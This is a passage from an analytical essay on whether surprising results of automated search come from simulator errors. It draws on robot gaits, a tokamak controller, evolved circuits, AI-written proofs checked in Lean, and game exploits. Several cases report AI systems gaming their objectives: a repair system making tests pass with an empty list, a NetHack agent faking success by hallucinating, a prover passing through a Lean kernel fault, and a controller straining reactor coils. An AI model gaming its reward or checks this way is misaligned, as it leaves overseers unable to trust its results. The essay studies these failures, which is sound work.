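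The problem is worse for larger robots. If every dimension of a robot grows by a factor of c, its mass grows by c³ and the stiffness it needs grows by about c⁴, because the limbs are longer as well as heavier. Its motors' maximum torque grows by only about c³, so a robot twice as tall reaches its torque limit at about half the joint error. An accurate simulator reproduces this limit, which leaves the policy little room to experiment. Softer simulated joints make learning easier, but the resulting policy won't transfer to the real robot.

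They first trained a policy for Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, in an idealised simulation with soft joint control and no friction, delay or torque limits. A second network learned to predict the robot's next pose under that policy. They then trained a new policy in an accurate, well-tested simulation to reproduce those poses as far as the physics allowed. The new policy worked on the real robot without further training.

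They tested only one robot and don't compare the result with a policy trained from the start in the accurate simulation. Their argument still makes any count of surprises harder to interpret. If a search in a more accurate simulator produces fewer strange gaits, this may be because the simulator has fewer errors to exploit, or because the search no longer explores widely enough to find unusual gaits that would have worked.

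### Which surprises accuracy removes

These experiments measured whether policies transferred and how much simulator errors could skew them, but none counted surprising strategies. They do support the narrower conclusion that exploits of engine errors become rarer when the simulator is accurate in the states the search reaches, or when noise makes its errors inconsistent. Improving average accuracy on recorded data is not enough to make these exploits rarer.

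Two incidents in Singh's audit are more informative about the other causes than the main results are. In one, the training program ran five predictors and subtracted their disagreement from the reward, to keep policies away from situations where the simulator was unreliable. In the simulator trained on 6 million transitions, this penalty was larger than any reward the policy could get by walking. The policy learned to end each simulated episode immediately, and the average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. The policy was exploiting the reward, even though this simulator was more accurate one step ahead than the released one.

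The other incident happened in the conventional physics simulation. Singh used the training program's reward to compare policies from nine versions of the released simulator. Policies from the two most damaged versions came third and fourth because they stood still and never fell. The physics was right, since a robot that stands still does stay upright. Singh had to write a new score that gave almost no credit for standing still.

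Dann and colleagues' method wouldn't prevent either kind of loophole if the real environment uses the same faulty score. A policy that earns 100 points for driving in circles in both the simulator and reality has no gap between its simulated and real scores. Greater accuracy should therefore remove surprises that come from engine errors but not those that come from the score. It shouldn't remove valid solutions either, unless it makes the search too cautious to find them.

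## Surprises in the physical world

If simulator bugs cause surprising strategies, a search that has to succeed in the real world, which has no engine errors, should surprise its designers less. Researchers have tested this in two ways, mostly without meaning to. Some run the transfer test, trying strategies from a simulator on the real system. Others use no simulator and score every candidate on real hardware.

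### Where a simulator and a robot disagree

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, mapped how well a four-legged robot's gaits worked both in a simulator and in reality. They kept the gaits simple enough to cover the whole range. Each of the robot's eight motors follows the rule

angle = 75° · (d·p₁ − p₂·sin(2πt − φ))

where t is the time in seconds, d is +1 for one diagonal pair of legs and −1 for the other, and φ delays the lower motor of each leg by a quarter of a cycle. The search can change only p₁, which sets the posture of the legs, and p₂, which sets how widely they swing. The score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

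Gaits were first evolved in the simulator in ten separate runs, and the best gait from each run was tested on the robot. These gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm in reality. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some gaits must have worked fairly well while others hardly moved the robot.

They then ran 5,500 trials on the real robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator had four main regions of good gaits. The robot had only one, and it overlapped with only part of one of the simulator's four. The best gait covered about 1,500 mm in both worlds, so the simulator didn't overestimate how far the robot could walk, but it mispredicted which gaits would take it that far.

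Mouret and colleagues blame two familiar problems, a contact model too crude to predict how feet slip and gaits that magnify small errors by keeping the robot on the verge of falling. They add that most engineers know roughly what their simulators get wrong and avoid relying on it, while a search does not penalize solutions that depend on those errors.

These results partly support the strong form, since most of the regions that worked well in the simulator did not on the real robot. But they only measure how often gaits failed, which doesn't show whether the gaits surprised anyone. The team expected a reality gap, and a strange gait was unlikely with only two adjustable numbers.

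The researchers accounted for the simulator's errors by testing some gaits on the robot during the search. Every 20 generations, they tried one simulated gait on the robot and measured how far its path differed from the simulated path. From about ten of these trials, a program estimated how well every other gait would transfer to the robot, and the search then looked for gaits that were both fast and likely to transfer well. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that the resulting gait covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality.

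Like domain randomisation, this leaves the simulator's errors in place but makes them harder to exploit. It may also remove some welcome surprises, because a gait that walks much farther in reality than in simulation scores poorly for predictability, as does one that falls over.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

The six-legged robot walked on its elbows in simulation. It was also a real machine, but *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) doesn't report that the real one walked that way. The researchers evolved the gaits in simulation to give the robot alternatives in case of damage. Their MAP-Elites grid had five levels of ground contact for each foot, or 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. After two weeks and 40 million simulated trials, the search had found a gait for about 13,000 of them.

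One surprise was a gait in which no foot touches the ground, which the team had thought impossible. Lehman and colleagues describe the elbow-walker in their picture as a "simulated robot". They add that the measurements leave out the first few tenths of a second, so any contact the feet make before the robot settles into its gait doesn't count.

The physical robot tried very few of the 13,000 gaits. It started with the one that had been fastest in simulation, measured its real speed, revised its predictions for similar gaits and chose again. It stopped once it found a gait that reached 90% of the best speed it predicted for any other. This took a median of three trials for an undamaged robot and eight for a damaged one. With so few trials, the robot would have tested an elbow gait only if the gait's predicted speed was very high.

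Even then, a successful walk on the robot's back would probably have scored zero. The robot measured distance with a camera fixed on top of its body, and when it flipped over, the software could wrongly report that it had moved several metres forwards or backwards. As a sensible precaution, Cully and colleagues replaced every reading below zero or above two metres with zero.

The simulator predicted ordinary gaits fairly well. The best simulated gaits reached about 0.40 m/s, and the undamaged robot reached a median of 0.32 m/s after its few trials, compared with 0.24 m/s for a gait designed by hand. This makes the elbow gait more believable, but an elbow may slide on the floor differently from a foot. A trial on the real robot takes about eight seconds. Until someone runs one with the elbow gait and measures the distance by hand, it will be unclear whether the gait works outside the simulator.

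### The reactor coils

Researchers at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a neural network in a simulator, then used it to control the magnetic coils of a real tokamak at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor in which the coils hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. EPFL's physicists had spent years refining conventional controllers, and many doubted that a neural network could match them.

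Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalls that the network held the plasma stable for two seconds, which awed the physicists. It did so partly with coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again, because they feared something would eventually break. The team retrained the controller without those coils, and it then controlled the plasma without the strain.

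This strategy passed the transfer test because the simulator modelled the plasma accurately enough. If the simulator had got the plasma badly wrong, the network would probably have lost control of it, and nobody would have learned that the strategy worked. A more accurate simulation of the plasma wouldn't have prevented the strategy, since the reward didn't count strain on the machine.

A simulator that included the coils' mechanical limits and stopped the trial when a coil broke might have discouraged the strategy if the damage came quickly. But the physicists feared a failure "at some point", perhaps after many runs, and a simulated trial lasting a few seconds would have ended long before then. The real reactor does have this limit, but exceeding it would break the reactor.

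### A tenth dimension

Mario Krenn's search for new experiments in quantum optics also began in a simulator, but the mistake was in Krenn's reasoning. In 2014, Krenn wrote a program that modeled how each piece of laboratory equipment changes the light passing through it. The program combined lasers, beam splitters, crystals and other parts at random and calculated the quantum state each set-up should produce. When the state was interesting, the program added the set-up to its toolbox as a new part for later designs.

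Krenn was looking for complex forms of entanglement, in which measurements on separate photons give linked results. As Krenn explains to Dharna and colleagues, a pair of photons has two-dimensional entanglement if both might be red or both might be green, and three-dimensional entanglement if both might also be blue. The program had two crystals that could each produce a three-dimensionally entangled pair. Multiplying the three possibilities from one crystal by the three from the other gives nine, which Krenn took to be the limit.

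A week later, the program had found a state with ten dimensions. Krenn discussed it for several days with Anton Zeilinger, the project's supervisor, before they understood how it worked. The limit of nine was based on the assumption that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all four photons or the second one did, and the two possibilities were in superposition. The paths were arranged so that the photons seemed to have passed through both crystals either way. The crystal they came from was therefore another property in which the photons could be entangled.

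The underlying trick was real physics, and Leonard Mandel's group had published an experiment based on it in 1991. Krenn didn't know about that experiment, and nobody had connected the trick with this kind of entanglement. Krenn's team then extended the idea by hand and found that they could describe such experiments as graphs, networks of points joined by lines. Other groups have since observed some of the effects that this description predicts.

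As far as the later work shows, the simulator was right and its author was wrong, so repairing the simulator would have changed nothing. This counts against the strong form, but it is only one case, in a field where researchers can calculate each component's behaviour far more exactly than they can calculate a foot slipping on a floor. The story also relies on Krenn's memory, although "at most nine" is a more definite expectation than most of the anecdotes include.

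Simulators have also produced useful objects. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer couldn't invent something even as simple as a table. Bentley evolved several, scoring them on having a flat top, staying upright under a load and being light enough to carry. Some had four legs, while one stood on a small, heavy base. Lehman and colleagues report that somebody built one of the tables and that it remained in use for nearly two decades.

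### A circuit that fitted one chip

Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a physical chip, so there was no simulator to exploit. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is made of small logic cells that a user can rewire by loading a new string of bits. For each candidate, the computer loaded the bits onto the chip and measured how the resulting circuit behaved. Thompson describes the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* as the first to evolve an FPGA's configuration directly.

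The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a block of 10 × 10 cells and no clock. Engineers normally give a digital chip a clock, a regular pulse that keeps its parts in step and can be used to measure time. The task looks very hard without one, because a single cell responds within nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, around a hundred thousand times as long.

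After 5,000 generations, the search had produced a circuit that separated the tones perfectly. Lehman and colleagues say that everyone had hoped for this result, but that the way the circuit worked was a surprise. The circuit depended on the temperature in the laboratory and on quirks in the manufacture of that particular chip. Thompson could hold many of the 100 cells at a constant value without harming performance. But performance fell when he disabled a few other cells, even though no wiring connected them to the working part of the circuit. They may have influenced their neighbours through some subtle electromagnetic effect.

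Conventional digital design avoids this by treating each signal as a 0 or a 1 and waiting for it to settle before using it. Between those values, a real cell is an analogue device, and its exact timing varies with temperature and from chip to chip. The search kept whatever made this chip give the right output, whether or not it followed that convention.

The circuit relied on unmodelled resources, one of the five causes. A standard logic simulator would give an unconnected cell no influence, so a search inside one could not have found this design. A search in a much more realistic simulator, one that included heat, stray fields and manufacturing defects, could have found it. Making a simulator more realistic can therefore give a search more to exploit.

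Whether the circuit is a valid solution depends on what its user wants. It is excellent for this chip in this room, but would be a poor design to mass-produce. The score rewarded only performance under the original conditions. Scoring each candidate on several chips at several temperatures should discourage circuits that depend on one chip or temperature, much as adding noise to a simulator discourages solutions that exploit its errors.

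### The oscillator that was a radio

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell wanted the search to find unexpected uses for its parts. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, they contrast the usual way of evolving sensors, which is to satisfy a long list of requirements, with evolution in nature. The tiny bones of the mammalian ear, for example, evolved from jaw bones, which had evolved from the gill arches of fish.

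They set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. Their search could connect transistors in many ways through a board of programmable switches. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers deliberately left out capacitors, which normally help set an oscillator's frequency. The score rewarded a circuit for producing any measurable signal, for coming close to 25 kHz, and for holding that frequency steadily. They rewarded even weak noise to give the search somewhere to start.

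One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but on an oscilloscope its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The copper tracks on the circuit board were acting as an antenna, and the transistors were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers rather than generating an oscillation themselves.

The equipment had measured each circuit for only 2 ms, long enough for 50 cycles at 25 kHz. A signal that drifts noticeably over 100 ms may look steady over 2 ms. The radio therefore arose both because stray signals were an unmodelled resource and because the short measurement let a circuit score well without oscillating steadily.

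Each cause suggests a test. Switching off the computers would remove the signals that the radios picked up, while measuring for longer would make the score more reliable. A longer measurement might not eliminate every radio, however, because some electronic equipment emits very steady signals, and the search would then favor radios that received those.

In a passage reproduced on *adaptive machines*, a page by the arts and research network FoAM, Bird and Layzell conclude from this that only unconstrained physical systems in real environments can construct new kinds of sensors. They knew of only one earlier such device, an electrochemical "ear" by Gordon Pask. The makers of the ear and the radio both built and tested their devices in real surroundings, using parts that had no fixed roles and responded to many kinds of stimulus.

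They are right that a simulated circuit can't receive a radio wave that nobody has put into the simulator. But "only" and "ever" are too strong, because a programmer could simulate the electromagnetic field of the whole room without having an antenna in mind, and a search might then discover reception. That would be slow and take a lot of computation, but it is possible. Krenn's program used only components that were already programmed into it, and it still found a use for them that Krenn hadn't imagined.

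### Spinning towards the light

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved robots with two wheels and two light sensors. The search set how strongly each sensor drove each wheel. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had described how to make such a robot approach a lamp by having the left sensor drive the right wheel and the right sensor drive the left wheel. If the lamp is to the left, the right wheel turns faster and swings the robot towards it. Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would find the same arrangement.

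The robots reached the light, but often in strange ways. Some reversed into it, and others spun in loops that drifted towards it. A spinning robot can do this by changing how tightly it turns according to how much light it detects. If it curves gently while heading towards the lamp and sharply while heading away, each loop leaves it a little closer.

Lehman and colleagues report that spinning worked better than the Braitenberg strategy in several ways, although it looks wasteful. At high speed, the Braitenberg robots couldn't correct their course quickly enough, while the spinners still reached the light. Spinning was also less affected by small differences between the robots' motors and sensors, and the spinners were less likely to get stuck in corners. It was a valid solution that came from physical robots.

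A search in a decent simulator would probably have found spinning too. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible settings produced useful spinning, while only a tiny share produced Braitenberg's solution, which needed a delicate balance. Slight mismatches between real motors may have given spinning a further advantage, which a simulator with identical robots would have missed.

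### Why hardware might surprise less

Thompson's circuit, the radio and the spinning robots show that surprises can occur without a simulator. They don't show how common such surprises are, and there are several reasons to expect fewer than in simulation. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) lists three drawbacks of evolving on hardware: time limits the number of trials, the parts wear out, and a robot may break while trying out bad movements.

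The shortage of trials probably matters most. At eight seconds each, the 40 million trials that Cully and colleagues ran in simulation would have kept a real robot busy nonstop for ten years. Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 uses some strange but effective strategy. About 400 of 40 million independent candidates would then use one. The chance of finding at least one among the 5,500 candidates that Mouret and colleagues tried on their robot would be about 5%. They also ran a small search of 20 trials directly on the robot, where the chance would be 0.02%. Real robots playing one round of hide-and-seek every minute would need more than 700 years to reach the 380 million games that came before box surfing.

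But a search with few trials misses valid solutions as well as flaws, and the same would be true in a simulator. If a physical search produces nothing strange, it may just have been short. Circuits are quick to test and can't fall over, which is probably why two of the best examples come from electronics.

Robots can also make use of trials run in a simulator. Cully and colleagues simulated an undamaged robot, then tried the resulting gaits on a real robot with damage such as a missing leg. The simulation was a poor model of the damaged robot, whose standard gait had slowed to about 0.04 m/s. Even so, the robot typically found a gait three to seven times as fast after about eight trials, because the simulation had produced thousands of different ways to walk.

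Safety precautions remove some surprises before anyone sees them. When Cully and colleagues tested an ordinary learning method on a real robot arm, many of its early attempts would have made the arm hit itself, and hundreds of such collisions could wear out the gearboxes. They simulated every posture first and gave any that caused a collision a low score without trying it on the arm. Such filters work for dangers somebody has foreseen, but the tokamak controller had no filter against using the wrong coils until the physicists saw it happen.

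Wear discourages a harmful strategy only if the damage affects the score before the evaluation ends. A gait that ruins a gearbox in a week can still win a five-second trial, just as a drifting signal could pass for a steady one over 2 ms. The stress on the tokamak was similar. In all three cases, the problem falls outside the measurement period, and perfectly accurate physics doesn't solve that.

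The best argument for expecting fewer surprises in the physical world is that it offers no free energy. A real robot can't swim by exploiting accumulated integration errors or leave the floor with 81 times the energy it started with, so exploits of this kind disappear. But evolved systems can still draw on energy from their surroundings. The evolved radio took its signal from the computers, and a robot on a sloping floor can coast downhill.

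The measuring equipment in real experiments can also be faulty. At 0.32 m/s, Cully's robot covered about 1.6 m in a five-second trial. A false reading of several metres for a robot on its back would have beaten every accurately measured gait, and without the two-metre limit the robot might have learned to flip over and stay there. That would have looked very much like an exploit of a simulator bug, even though the physics was real. On 40 gaits that the team also measured by hand, the typical reading was only 2.2% too low, but one rare, large error can badly mislead a search even when average accuracy is excellent.

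### Is the designer's knowledge the real problem?

These cases suggest that surprises come from gaps in the designer's model of the world, and that simulator bugs are only one way those gaps appear. Krakovna and colleagues similarly describe exploits as failures of abstraction. Dharna and colleagues write that learning environments usually capture only the behaviour their designers anticipated, and that an agent is bound only by what someone has implemented. In a laboratory, where nobody implements the environment's rules, the agent is bound only by physics.

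The reply connects cases that otherwise look unrelated. NERO's developers didn't know about a bug in their game engine, and Bird and Layzell hadn't allowed for the radio waves in their laboratory. The reply fits the tokamak case less well, because the physicists knew those coils were a bad choice, but neither the reward nor the list of available actions reflected that knowledge.

Krenn's case fits the "incomplete model" explanation even less well, because Krenn had programmed the behaviour of every component and still hadn't worked out what they could do together. The same was probably true of Watson and Ficici, who had built their robots. Someone can have a complete description of a system without knowing all its consequences, just as an algorithm can surprise its author. "Incomplete model" therefore covers both missing facts and consequences that nobody has worked out.

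This distinction does not fully defend the strong form, because surprises can apparently occur even when a simulator matches its specification exactly. Krenn's tenth dimension came out of a small, well-specified world whose rules the program seems to have followed correctly. An exact match would prevent surprises that depend on stray fields, radio waves or warm rooms left out of the specification, even if the specification were unrealistic. Thompson's circuit, for example, could never have evolved in a simulator that treated the chip as perfect logic.

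The reply has its own weakness, because it is nearly true by definition. Every surprise contradicts somebody's expectations, and one can always attribute that to an incomplete model. The reply also can't count against the weak form, because a simulator bug is something a designer may not know about. Both claims would be true if most of the gaps in designers' knowledge concerned their simulators.

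The simulator-bug explanation is not trivial in this way, because it locates the gap in the simulator and so predicts that repairing the simulator will help. The incomplete-model reply needs a prediction of its own, and the obvious one is that surprise should depend on what the observer knows. One could show Krenn's toolbox to physicists who know Mandel's experiment and to others who don't, and ask each group for the highest dimension the toolbox could produce. If the first group did better, knowledge would have reduced the surprise without any change to the simulator. One could also ask plasma physicists and machine-learning researchers to predict how a controller would use a reactor's coils. The physicists would probably name more of the dangers, although even they were surprised that the strategy worked.

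The two explanations also imply different remedies. If bugs are the main problem, the designer should improve the simulator. If the problem is the designer's knowledge, it may be better to show the strategies to people with different expertise before running them, and to test them under conditions that weren't part of the search. This work could in principle be finished for a simulator, because its code is finite. But Bird and Layzell warn that evolution on hardware can exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior", and no one has a complete list of those characteristics for even one room.

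## Surprises in games, proof checkers and other working software

The rules of Go fit on a page, so a program can implement them exactly. A physics engine only approximates a real floor, and nobody can list everything in a room that might affect a circuit. If most surprises came from a gap between a simulator and the thing it imitates, they should be rare in software that imitates nothing, such as a Go program.

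### Worlds that imitate nothing

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make this type of move only on the third or fourth line. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalls that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players now regard the move as reasonable.

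Teachers had taught that rule long before the match, so hindsight can't have changed what people expected. The move was a valid solution, and the game had no flaw to fix. As with Krenn's quantum experiments, people knew all the rules but hadn't worked out what followed from them.

Tierra, the block of computer memory in which self-copying programs evolved parasites, doesn't imitate anything outside itself either. Lehman and colleagues report that its creator, Tom Ray, expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened, but it produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing.

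The parasites arose from the way Tierra's programs found instructions. To jump to another part of its code, a program searched for a short pattern, called a template, that matched one it already had. The matching template could also lie in a neighbour's code, and the program then ran the neighbour's instructions. A parasite could therefore use a neighbour's copying routine instead of carrying its own, which made its genome shorter and faster to copy. Hyper-parasites then captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Some programs cooperated with identical neighbours, and cheats stole processor time from the cooperators.

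Ray wanted an interesting tree of life, and Tierra doesn't model an existing system, so it is hard to say what would make it more accurate. Even its copying errors are deliberate, because the programs wouldn't mutate without them. One could still call the parasites the result of an interface flaw, since Ray hadn't foreseen them and could have prevented them by confining each program to its own templates.

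Designers can overlook regularities even in small, exact worlds. Laura Grabowski's team evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could sense whether there was food beneath them and when to turn, but not where the trail ended, so the team expected even the best organism to take one step too many and incur a small penalty. In one run, however, an organism evolved a step counter, stopped exactly at the end and got a perfect score. The solution was elegant for that trail, but a counter that always stops after the same number of steps would presumably fail on a longer one.

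Babak Hodjat's team evolved sets of rules for a multiplexer, a device that selects which of several input signals to pass on. Some of the winning sets seemed to have too few rules to work, so the team suspected a bug. They tested a winner on every possible input and it was right every time, which ruled out a fault in the scoring. The evolved rules relied on the order in which the program evaluated them, so fewer rules were needed.

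### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A fairly small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the checking and rejects proofs that are only nearly right.

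On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed, concerns problems such as Max Cut, where the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no fast method is likely to work for every network. A technique called semidefinite programming quickly finds fairly good divisions. The conjecture implies that, for a range of such problems, doing even slightly better than this technique is also NP-hard.

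Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, to an AI's proof of a conjecture she had worked for years towards proving. Many of her colleagues had doubted the conjecture and were surprised that it was true. She had never doubted it, but the proof's construction astonished her. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a redundant way of writing down information so that a simple test can detect errors. The AI's proof uses a new recursive code, which she called "some alien craziness", instead of the familiar long code or short code.

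In another result from the release, the AI proved that a quantum computer can efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it can consult a suitable classical function. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007 whether this was possible, and Aaronson writes that most people in the field expected that it wasn't.

These results are valid solutions to exactly stated problems, so faulty physics cannot explain them. They are less informative about open-ended search, because each problem gave the model a fixed target. They also show that a result can be known to be correct before anyone understands it. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

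Checking also removes surprising results that are simply wrong. The release contained 722 papers, and about 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. That is what one would expect if checking catches errors, but three papers sharing one error are too few to measure how much it helped. The release came with a warning, repeated in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues".

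### Faults in the checker

The kernel is itself a program, so it can have bugs, just as a game engine can. In July 2026 people learned of one through the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it.

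The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that when certain nested definitions had a parameter they never used, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it. The parameter could therefore contain a meaningless expression, which a proof could use to derive a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies every statement, the same fault would have allowed a "proof" that the Collatz conjecture is true. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short derivation of a contradiction three days later, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

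Lean users can guard against such faults by also checking a proof with an independent program. The main one at the time, nanoda, checked the spot that the kernel had missed. But a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the disproof was built in a way that passed both programs. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Two proof checkers offer less protection against a search than against invalid proofs picked at random. Suppose that each checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 10,000, and that their faults are unrelated. A random invalid proof would then pass both about once in 100 million attempts. But a search that rewards acceptance can work towards a proof that both checkers wrongly accept, and one such proof is enough for it to succeed.

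Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is sceptical about independent checkers for a more practical reason. He notes that other proof assistants have had similar bugs, but says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported some cases that would qualify. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. It found several, and Nanoda caught all of them. The developers fixed them along with the original fault. However, these examples came from a deliberate search rather than from a false theorem that anybody had believed.

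Faults outside the logic of Lean's kernel can also mislead its users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in a function that cuts pieces out of text, which made check marks appear beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Ilunga's team found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method.

All these faults are engine errors, and they surprised Lean's developers. Their existence doesn't show that AI systems exploit them when they are supposed to be doing mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, though he has seen publicity stunts made to look like unprompted attempts.

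A 2025 report that a DeepSeek prover had exploited a fault in Lean may be an exception. It could also be compatible with Breitner's remark, which is about agents that go looking for a bug. A prover trained by reinforcement learning wouldn't need to look for one, because if an invalid proof happened to pass during training, the reward would make similar proofs more likely, just as selection spread the twitch among Sims's swimmers.

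Lean's developers have since come close to removing this class of fault. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean. Under Breitner's supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it rules out programming mistakes in the checker. It doesn't cover the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run, so Breitner also used AI to translate the checker into Rust, where the same faults are unlikely to recur. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

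A physics engine can't have quite this kind of guarantee. Someone could prove that its code solves a set of equations correctly, but there is no written specification of the real world to check those equations against.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem written in two lines of Lean:

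for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This plausible-looking statement is false because natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A working kernel will therefore reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than people intended is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

Of 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Neither OpenAI nor its model misrepresented the code. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and Xena's impression is that it published some formalisations before they were finished.

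A theorem's formal statement isn't always easy to read. The company Axiom has used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the ones that matter. Xena argues that by far the best evidence for the definitions being right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. That argument is reasonable for a mistake that would make the theorem false, but less reassuring for one that would make it easier to prove.

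A written proof can also differ from its Lean version when both are meant to prove the same theorem. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. The mismatch doesn't make the Lean proof invalid, but it means that checking the Lean proof doesn't verify the written one. An AI system that succeeds whenever Lean accepts its translation can change the meaning and still succeed. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

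Gaps of this kind are misspecified objectives, which better checkers don't fix. The anecdotes include a program-repair system called GenProg, which "fixed" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list. The tests only checked whether the output was in order, and an empty list counts as sorted. One could correctly prove in Lean that the repaired program always returns a sorted list, but the specification would still omit the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

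### Old games and new players

Most software has not been proved correct, and even a game that people have played for decades can still contain undiscovered bugs. A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train players for Q\*bert, an old Atari game. One player found a sequence of moves that completed the first level but kept the game from advancing to the next. All the platforms began to blink, and the player collected points until the trial ended.

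The best previous score for a computer player of Q\*bert was about 24,000, and this player reached nearly a million. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it must have rolled over about nine times. Lehman and colleagues report that even Q\*bert's original developers hadn't known about the bug, although they had worked on a different version of the game. Another player used a known bug. It scored points by luring an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it, and for some reason it didn't lose a life.

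The bug was in Q\*bert itself, so a perfect copy of the game would have reproduced it. Years of use mostly test the situations that users get into. Someone playing for fun wants to see the next level and has little reason to repeat an odd route that might prevent it. An evolutionary search isn't guided by that preference, so it can reach parts of the program that decades of play have not.

The tic-tac-toe tournament, in which one player's distant opening move crashed its opponents, used newer software that students had written for a class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The winning player was an evolved neural network whose output passed through an exponential function, so a small change inside the network could produce a very distant move. An internal value of 5 gives a distance of about 150 squares, and a value of 14 gives more than a million.

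Many of the other programs enlarged their boards to include each new move. A full grid a million squares on each side has a trillion squares, which would take up a terabyte at one byte per square. The opening move was legal but terrible as a tic-tac-toe move. If the opponents had stored only the occupied squares, the trick would have wasted the player's turn, so sturdier software would have prevented this surprise.

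The NetHack case is different because the game worked correctly. NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game played through text commands. Martin Klissarov's team trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character between four and nine levels down. Earlier learning methods had often failed at this, but the new agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts.

When the researchers watched the agent play, they found that it spent its time on the first level hunting for a monster called a yellow mould. Eating the mould makes the character hallucinate, and every monster on the screen then keeps changing its appearance at random. Often, a monster next to the agent would eventually look like the Oracle. The scoring code checked only what was on the screen, so it recorded a success.

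The hallucination and the Oracle both worked as the game's designers intended. The mistake was in a scoring rule that someone had added later. Lehman and colleagues consider misspecified objectives like this one the most common source of surprise. Earlier algorithms had never found the loophole. The new agent learned from a language model's judgements about which events looked like progress, and the researchers suspect that it found the loophole because it explored better. An environment that has seemed sound for years can therefore still fail under a more capable search.

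A Minecraft agent from OpenAI also exploited a difference between what the screen shows and what has happened in the game. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it and can't use it. This glitch is harmless for human players, but the agent's reward counted the phantom items as real, so the agent learned to produce them and never made the tools it needed for later tasks. An agent whose prior training covered only the first few minutes of human games, in which people nearly always make these tools properly, didn't learn to exploit the glitch.

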